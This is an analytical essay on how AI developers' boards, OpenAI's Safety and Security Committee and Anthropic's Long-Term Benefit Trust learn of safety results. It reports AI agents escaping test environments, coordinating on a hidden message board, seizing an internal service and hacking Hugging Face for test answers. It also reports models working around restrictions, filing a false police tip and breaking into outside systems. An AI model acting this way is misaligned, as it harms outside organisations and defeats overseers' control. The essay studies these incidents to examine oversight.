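A judge decides whether a derivative suit may proceed, so a founder with voting control can't simply veto it. Shareholders can argue that the directors are too close to the founder to judge the claim fairly, but in Delaware the founder's power to remove directors doesn't prove this by itself. Control alone also doesn't make a founder responsible for oversight. McCormick rejected a claim that a group of eXp's shareholders owed such a duty merely because they controlled the company, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Chancery Court Sends A Clear Message*. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk do owe duties to their companies, because they are chief executives and directors as well as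 controlling shareholders.

At Anthropic, the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. If those directors ignored a dangerous result, the Trust could replace them without having to prove bad faith.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation, and its directors have much stronger protection. Its bylaws, as described in its *S-1/A* listing document, allow only shareholders who hold at least 3% of the company, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to bring a derivative suit. They must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX warns investors that further challenges are possible.

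The Texas list does not include failure of oversight. In a summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, Robert Rhee (2026) treats failed oversight as a form of bad faith separate from intentional misconduct and from knowingly breaking the law. If Texas judges agree, SpaceX's directors could have no system for learning about xAI's safety tests and face no liability for it. An executive who deliberately deleted a result would be easier to hold liable, but only an investor with a 3% stake could bring the claim.

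Disputes of this kind go to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback. SpaceX's bylaws also bar shareholders from bringing class actions over their own losses, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* (2026) explains. Fan and Nguyen trace xAI's original corporate structure, like Anthropic's, to concerns about AI safety. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, the developer whose directors are least exposed to safety lawsuits.

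Microsoft is also incorporated outside Delaware, in Washington State. The state's judges often look to Delaware rulings on directors' duties but don't have to follow them.

Legal scholars disagree about whether special governance structures make up for weak enforcement. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that those at OpenAI and Anthropic may be poorly equipped to ensure safety. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Fried and co-authors, warns that guardians of a company's mission can hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. Its example, which Fortune (2026) summarised, is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream brand in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Such directors are hard for a chief executive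 to intimidate, but also hard to remove if they neglect their job.

### Lawsuits against AI developers' directors

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 14, 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Shareholders have since sued directors at several developers, but over other kinds of harm.

On June 30 a shareholder accused Microsoft's directors of knowingly allowing the company to infringe copyrights in developing its AI products, as The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, described a November suit in a California federal court over Alphabet's use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train its models. The suit closest to a safety case is one that Berg (2026) reported the same month in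 *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*, in which an investor alleges that Meta's leaders ignored criminals who preyed on young users and designed its platforms to addict teenagers. That suit concerns social media and doesn't require anyone to show what an AI model could do in a test.

In all three cases the shareholders could point to earlier legal trouble. Copyright holders had already sued Microsoft, Alphabet faced many lawsuits, and Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion to state enforcers. This pattern is expected given the distinction between lawbreaking and business risk, because an earlier case gives shareholders both an alleged violation and a measurable loss. Shareholders who want to sue over a hidden safety evaluation will probably also have to wait for a regulator's penalty or a large settlement.

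People without shares have begun to sue the companies themselves. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in California over incidents in which AI models acted outside human control. They allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. The nonprofits want a court order against the companies and have not sued any directors, so the court could rule without considering what a board knew.

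## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

In May 2024, six months after OpenAI's directors dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September. A year later it gained stronger powers under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and by May 2026 it had twice formally asked the company to delay releases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Staff had seen warning signs for weeks, so the case is a good test of how warnings reach the committee.

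### From Altman's committee to an independent one

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28 and named four directors to lead it: Altman; Bret Taylor, the board's chair; Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board and the committee in June.

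The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and recommend changes to the full board. Its membership suited that task because the people who ran the tests could explain them to the directors. It was much less suited to checking on management, because Altman was also a member and would have been present if a director had asked in a meeting whether the head of safety systems disagreed with him.

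As a result of the review, the committee became an independent oversight committee, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. OpenAI's list of members no longer included Altman, Taylor or any employee.

OpenAI also said that company leaders would brief the new committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release. The committee had already reviewed the test results for o1, which OpenAI launched that month. It would also have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This last promise matters most for a board that once depended on its chief executive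 for information, since it gives directors a second source. But OpenAI didn't explain who chooses the representatives, or whether they can speak to the committee without an executive present.

### How a result reaches the committee

Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee decides on a release after the internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The committee can review that decision but has no formal role before it is made. To see test results before a major release, directors therefore depend on a briefing that OpenAI promised in 2024 but that isn't part of the framework.

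A briefing tied to releases is also little help with problems that arise at other times. OpenAI has a fast track for sudden changes in its understanding of a severe risk. The advisory group handles a report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leadership. The fast track includes no step for informing the committee.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes a separate process for incidents, in which staff assess how severe an incident is, notify "appropriate internal teams" and work out whether the law requires a report to the authorities. Staff have to meet legal deadlines for those reports, but the published description sets no deadline for telling directors. Someone at the company may still tell them promptly.

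The committee's role in setting the rules also looks weaker than OpenAI first suggested. In 2024, the company planned a single safety and security framework that the committee would approve. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and management decides on them, as it does on releases. Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI presents material updates to the committee "for oversight". Neither framework requires the committee to approve changes, though the 2024 plan may have concerned a different document.

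Any employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This makes it harder to conceal a result, because many people can learn what the testers found and some of them may be willing to contact a director.

### What California and Delaware required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, 2025, lists the terms on which California agreed not to oppose the plan. Delaware issued a separate statement with closely matching terms. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sets the two documents side by side, clause by clause.

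Under Clause 8, the PBC's charter must require its board to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when dealing with safety and security issues. Neither directors nor members of the safety committee may consider shareholders' financial interests on these issues. But under the Preparedness Framework, an executive decides on releases. Although Altman is a director of the PBC, it is not obvious that the clause covers decisions he makes as chief executive, or those of a designee who doesn't sit on the board.

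Clause 9 keeps the committee within the nonprofit and requires a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This sounds stronger than anything in the framework. Under a true approval right, a release has to wait until the committee agrees, so directors who have not been briefed can withhold their consent. But "an effective approval right" could also mean that the committee can block an action only if it learns of it in time.

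Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has to approve only releases or also other decisions, such as restarting a dangerous test. The contract would probably settle this. OpenAI had to send it to California's attorney general but has not made it public, according to Not For Private Gain, and has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The board has also not published its September 2024 resolution defining the committee's authority.

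Clause 10 gives the committee's chair the strongest right to information. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. The chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and receives all information regularly shared with that board, plus anything else its directors receive on AI safety and security. As chair, Kolter can therefore compare what management tells the PBC's directors about a model with what it told his committee.

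But the chair's right under clause 10 covers only what the PBC's board has already received. If an executive withholds a bad result from both boards, the clause does not entitle the chair to see it. Only the chair has this right, so the other committee members depend on their seats on the PBC's board or on what Kolter passes on.

Clause 11 lets the committee require protective measures, "up to and including" halting a release, even if the model falls below the company's risk thresholds. Management writes those thresholds, so without this clause it could answer an objection by showing that the model fell below them. The clause also lets the committee act on behaviour that no threshold covers. It is less explicit about stopping training or internal testing, although the committee's general remit includes model development. OpenAI must notify California before any material change to the committee's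 authority.

Clause 13 requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the help it reasonably needs for its mission, including employees and access to models and advanced research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, the committee could have the board require the PBC to provide engineers to rerun a doubtful test, and management couldn't refuse because of the cost. But the clause doesn't provide staff automatically, so someone on the board has to request them.

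The agreement also requires senior members of the PBC to be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee to be available twice a year. The clause doesn't mention the safety committee. The attorney general, who is the official best placed to notice if directors aren't getting information, may therefore hear mainly from management.

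### The delays Kolter described

Kolter testified about the committee's work at the Musk v. Altman trial on May 12, 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

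The delays caused by the committee's questions may be better evidence of its influence than the two formal requests. A question delays a release only if the company waits for the answer, so management evidently treated the committee's review as something to finish before launch. OpenAI's outside directors had no chance to review ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, which they learned about from Twitter. The committee asked questions so often that the first set of papers probably left out something the members wanted in many cases, though a careful committee would ask for more even if the papers were good.

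Little else is public. In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't name the models, give reasons for the delays or say how long they lasted. It is also unclear whether the two requests came before or after the October 2025 agreement, whether OpenAI changed the models in response, and whether management could have refused. A week's delay to finish a report would be much weaker evidence of independence than a two-month delay that let a competitor launch first.

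The lack of pushback is equally hard to interpret without those details. Management may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may never have asked for anything burdensome. Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee in a lawsuit against the organisation whose board he sits on. He could also speak only about models and results that had reached the committee.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

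In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for answers to the test. Not For Private Gain puts the number of agents involved at around 700.

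OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on July 21. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board |
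| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5 | After an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, made fixes and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
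| July 19 | Another security alert pointed to unusual activity by agents | Began stopping the tests and investigating |
| July 20 | Responders found login details that matched some of those stolen from Hugging Face | Connected the two incidents and informed Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI understood what had happened a week later, nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents behaving this way.

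The committee knew about the intrusion by July 21, when OpenAI wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls. Three days later, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier signs. Not For Private Gain made this point in September, after OpenAI published its technical report, and asked the company to disclose how it kept the committee informed.

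A part-time committee shouldn't hear about every security alert. The June alert came from a test designed to make models attack software, so suspicious network activity may not have looked strange to the person on call. The discovery on July 5 was more serious, because agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A rule requiring someone to tell the committee about any such loss of control would have guaranteed directors a chance to ask questions before testing resumed two days later. They could have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and if the question had reached the right team, they would have learned that someone had.

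But the warning first got lost well below the board. One team saw the message board in May and responders found it again in June, yet the leaders dealing with the July outage did not know it existed or grasp why it mattered. A committee that asked only those leaders would have received an honest but badly incomplete answer. This can happen without anybody trying to hide anything, and a better-informed chief executive or a braver director wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

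The committee's usual briefings also did not cover the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had built it for internal research and never intended to release it, so there was no upcoming launch that would have brought its test results to the directors. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, played a smaller part.

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misbehaviour contributed to the incident. It wrote that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of these signs. It also stressed that it had tested the isolated environment beforehand and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team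 more than a day before the break-in.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general took a harsher view in an August 3 letter to Altman, writing that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks" and that multiple red flags had preceded the intrusion. They told the company to preserve its records and protect employees who report wrongdoing, and asked it to stop tests of this kind until it showed that it could control them. The letter relied on press reports and came three weeks before the technical report.

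After the report, Not For Private Gain argued that the details OpenAI gave strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It quoted an employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise cited the technical report as evidence that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

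The two sides disagree more about what staff should have understood at the time than about the facts. OpenAI's explanation is plausible for late May, when a team saw something new and may not have realised what it could lead to. It is weaker for July 7, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service. The company resumed hacking tests after fixing the weaknesses it had found, without understanding how the agents had been working together.

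The attorneys general used "red flags" in its everyday sense. For a red-flags claim under Delaware law, shareholders would have to show that a warning reached the directors, and no public evidence shows that one did before July 19. Shareholders could instead argue that the board had no system for hearing about incidents, but the committee's regular briefings would make bad faith hard to prove.

### Pauses and new rules

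After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let this work resume case by case. In August it announced the two-week pause in training described earlier, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain.

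OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pause as a response to the intrusion and to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. It does not mention the committee's role in the decision. The members may have pressed for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

On June 27 the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rules that came with the pause address that mistake. Automated monitors now check the actions and reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

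OpenAI is also adding rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. The rule on stopping and restarting tests bears on the decision of July 7. The published plan assigns these tasks to teams inside the company and sets no severity level at which someone must inform the committee. But OpenAI said that the committee provides independent oversight of its safety practices and that the repairs had gone through its usual governance processes.

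The new controls did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a research model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20 through a gap in the environment's network filtering. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time until October 1.

During that pause the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers and reported no role for the committee. Kolter had testified four months earlier, so this can't be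 one of his two cases. Management is evidently willing to delay some releases itself, but outsiders can't tell whether it does so partly because the committee would otherwise object.

In November OpenAI published further changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The new safety reviews between the stages of a model's life should reveal problems earlier than a briefing shortly before launch would.

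These reviews might not have caught the July problem, though. The model behind the intrusion was still in research and used by a small number of employees, so it had probably not reached the first review. For a model at that stage, the committee depends on someone reporting an incident.

### Part-time members and borrowed knowledge

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the capacity to use its powers well. All its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its general operations, but in September 2026 it still had no chief executive. The contract on shared resources is not public, so the nonprofit may have staff that OpenAI hasn't announced.

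Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave critics further evidence to cite when he testified in Musk v. Altman. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not, and described it as a "grantmaking organization". He said the PBC was the part that did AI research and "ensures safety". His answer is consistent with a committee that relies on the company's employees for nearly everything it knows, although the question was about research, which a committee can oversee without doing any itself.

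Clause 13 offers a partial remedy, since the nonprofit can demand help from the PBC's employees. An engineer on loan from the PBC could explain a test to the directors but would later return to a manager whose decisions the committee had questioned. A few analysts employed by the nonprofit would be freer to disagree with management. They could read the full test records between meetings, follow incidents at the research stage and tell committee members what to ask. The outside assessors OpenAI signed up in November could also help if their findings go directly to the committee.

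The overlap between the nonprofit's board and the PBC's board creates a different problem. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, so every other member of the committee helped govern the business whose releases the committee could stop. The nonprofit could remove the PBC's directors, but those directors included most of its own board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who were appointed to both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

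One advantage of the overlap is that directors on both boards see the commercial company's papers and know more about its plans. The agreement is also meant to limit the conflict by making the mission the only thing directors may consider on safety, and by requiring yearly training on their duties to each board, provided by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. These measures do not make it easy for directors to block a launch soon after discussing its expected revenue.

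### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September, which addressed some of these objections. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems act as people intend, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He is the committee's second member with the technical background to question a test result. He is also the second with no duties to the commercial company, because he is only an observer on the PBC's board.

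The appointment also appears to meet clause 14, which gave OpenAI a year to have one more director besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. However, the clause refers to a "current" director, and Christiano was not on the board when OpenAI signed, so California could insist that an existing director leave the PBC's board, though a newcomer with no history there arguably serves the clause's purpose better.

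Christiano is another part-time member because he still has a government job. In that job, he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. This prevents a conflict of interest but also removes an experienced evaluator from the government's testing.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these figures subjective. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Given these views, he is unlikely to accept vague assurances from management. But he has only one vote on the committee, and he can apply his expertise only to the results he sees.

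Christiano also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee does poorly by that standard. Outsiders know that it asked for two delays and oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident, but not what it learned or changed in either case.

The annual report that clause 17 requires could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI had not published its first one when Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's compliance in September 2026, and the group expected it soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October. The group asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers, how the company informed the committee about incidents, and how much money and staff the committee had. The agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress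 towards the mission, so OpenAI could probably comply by writing at length about its products and grants and including only a paragraph on the committee.

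## What directors are told at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's safety policy, unlike OpenAI's, specifies documents that management must send to the directors, though executives usually send them after making the relevant decision. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published much less about what their boards receive. Outsiders can trace a test result only as far as senior management at Google, Microsoft and Meta, and less far at xAI.

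### Who decides at Anthropic

Under the current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether staff have assessed the risks adequately and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

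The officer also interprets the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it and receives staff reports of possible violations. The officer may therefore have to look into a complaint about a decision they approved. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them or what happens if they disagree with Amodei, so it's unclear whether the officer is a check on the chief executive or a deputy.

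Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported by Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

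### What the board receives, and when

Anthropic's directors get most of their formal information from risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers test results, safeguards, the remaining risk and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Staff experts write a draft and other employees criticise it. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and must "promptly" send it to the board, along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

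The feedback is probably the most useful part for a director, because it shows employees' objections next to the conclusion. But directors receive the objections after the executives have decided, so a director who agrees with an objection has to reopen the decision. Directors also see the report without the cuts that Anthropic makes for the public.

Directors who relied on these reports alone could also hear about a model late. Each report describes the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, the first report to cover it might not come out for almost seven months.

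Shorter analyses fill part of this gap. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research. Management judges whether a model meets either condition. The rule on informing the board mentions only the full risk reports, although directors can read anything the company publishes.

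The policy Anthropic replaced in February 2026 tied its reports to individual models, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received those reports before the company released a model. The newer reports describe overall risk more fully, including how Anthropic's safeguards have changed since the previous report, but they are less useful to someone who wants to object to a particular launch.

### When directors must approve

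The board and the Trust have a real veto only when Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. This may be the hardest decision the company will face. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. An executive can now argue that a dangerous model should go ahead because rivals are about to release something similar. That argument is easy to make under commercial pressure, which is a good reason to require approval from people outside management.

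The veto applies only if the comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in the decision. Executives who want to avoid a vote could stress the model's safeguards and mention competitors only briefly. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps make the decision, also interprets the policy. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds, and how management, the board and the Trust would settle a disagreement, but the policy gives no procedure for either.

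Directors may also have to vote before they know what outside experts think. When Anthropic arranges an external review, the reviewers get the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before directors consider the report, but hasn't promised to. The board could refuse to vote until the comments arrive, which would delay the vote by about a month.

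Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. Either the board or the Trust can decide that the omissions are that serious, so management can't avoid a review by calling them minor. The Trust can also request a review of any risk report, which is valuable when trustees suspect a problem but lack the expertise to find it.

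### Reports from Anthropic's staff

Employees can report suspected violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic updates the board every quarter on all these reports, including those it couldn't confirm. If it confirms one that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly.

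Including unconfirmed reports is sensible, because a manager who wanted to bury a complaint could otherwise do so by finding it unsubstantiated. With a quarterly list, directors can see if five people complained about the same test and ask how management investigated. But the policy doesn't specify who must present the update, so the officer may be the one summarising complaints about the officer's own work.

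If a complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. This requirement may not be enough to bypass management. Anthropic's filing lists Dario Amodei as a director and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as chair of the board, so sending the complaint to either of them would satisfy the rule. Requiring the director to be independent would close this gap.

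The process also covers only violations of the policy, so it may not cover an employee's concern that a test was badly designed or that a summary makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic has two other channels for staff, an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum might get the test fixed, but Anthropic's description of it doesn't mention passing concerns to directors.

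Many employees can check what the board has seen. Anthropic must share the complete risk report with at least 200 of them, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have ordinary security clearance. Until July 2026, everyone with that clearance received the complete version. The new minimum is under 4% of a workforce of about 5,300. The company reasonably wanted to protect its most sensitive information as it grew, but fewer people can now notice if something is missing.

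About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could find out whether the executives sent the board every required document, but it isn't supposed to judge whether those documents were accurate about the risk.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic said it created the Trust because corporate law's main accountability mechanisms push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. An unsafe model could harm many people who own no shares. Under Anthropic's design, five trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors.

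The trustees, who appoint most of the directors, receive the same risk reports and internal feedback as the board. Management must also brief them regularly on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy contains no such requirement for the board, perhaps because Anthropic assumes that a board will be briefed anyway.

Members of Anthropic's Trust might struggle to use what they hear about safety evaluations. In July 2026 the trustees appointed Ben Bernanke, an economist and former head of the US Federal Reserve, to join them (Anthropic, 2026). Neil Shah, who chairs the Trust, comes from global health. People with such backgrounds can recognise an evasive answer, and Bernanke has dealt with a crisis in which institutions misjudged their own risks. They are less likely to see that a test was too easy or that a model had detected it was being tested. In *Anthropic Files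 Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the Trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The Trust also can't act directly on a bad result. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives the Trust no power to dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade the directors it appointed to act, or replace them with others who would. Replacing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. The threat of replacement is more useful, because directors who know the trustees have read the same report have a reason to read it carefully.

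Trustees can speak publicly through Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the Trust. The company plans to publish the report every year.

### What the S-1 filing shows about risk oversight

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. According to The Standard's account of the S-1 filing, the members of the board's new safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

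The Trust appointed Narasimhan to the board. According to Anthropic, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a company can make a trial's results look better than they were. Neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher. The committee has only two members, so it loses half its capacity when Narasimhan is busy with the drug company he runs.

According to the filing, the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. The Responsible Scaling Policy refers only to the board as a whole, so it doesn't entitle committee members to anything that other directors don't get, though they may receive detailed briefings in practice.

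The founders' 50.1% of the votes also lets them elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, so public investors angry about lost revenue can't replace the board for delaying a profitable model. But if the founders want to hurry a release, the only organised opposition will come from the Trust and the directors it chooses.

The Trust may be less able to oppose them than its four seats suggest. Founders and employees acting together can overrule it, according to thezvi. Employees vote on certain special matters through a separate class of shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An outside investor who believed the company was ignoring the Trust could sue only if it had held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares continuously for a year and kept that stake throughout the lawsuit. The trustees can enforce the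 agreement themselves, so this limit matters mainly if they fail to.

Daniela Amodei's roles matter more for the everyday flow of information. As chair, she would normally have a large say in the board's agenda, and therefore in how long directors spend on a test result. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules would usually reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. In most companies, the lead independent director can add an item to the agenda or meet with the outside directors without management, which makes Hastings the obvious person for a worried employee to approach.

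### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam. They later called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

The tip was one of several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9. During tests and internal work, Anthropic's models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

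It is reasonable to expect directors to hear about a pattern of models getting around restrictions, though not about one spam message, because such a pattern bears directly on whether the company can control more capable models. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, and a single case rarely looks important to the person who finds it. OpenAI's staff had the same difficulty before the Hugging Face intrusion.

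The tip doesn't clearly fit any of Anthropic's written triggers. Submitting it probably didn't violate a policy about catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't belong in the quarterly update. A risk report should discuss evidence about how models behave, but the next one could be months away. The Trust's briefings might have included it if someone thought it worth mentioning.

Faster escalation could have shortened only the part of the delay after staff discovered the incident. To discover it sooner, Anthropic needed better monitoring of what its models did online. If a rule had required any unauthorised action against an outside organisation to go to the safety and risk committee within a few days, staff would not have had to judge whether this one was serious enough. It is not publicly known when the board or the Trust learned of the tip, or whether either had a part in suspending internet access.

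More serious incidents had already come to light that summer. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in those cases. The board's role in the response is not publicly known either. By August, the false tip was several weeks old, and directors who heard about the break-ins that month had good reason to ask what else the models had been doing online.

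### Google's councils and Alphabet's board

Google has several internal councils between its testers and its directors. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets levels at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm, and tests are meant to detect when a model is approaching one. In the February 2025 version, a response plan then goes for approval to bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

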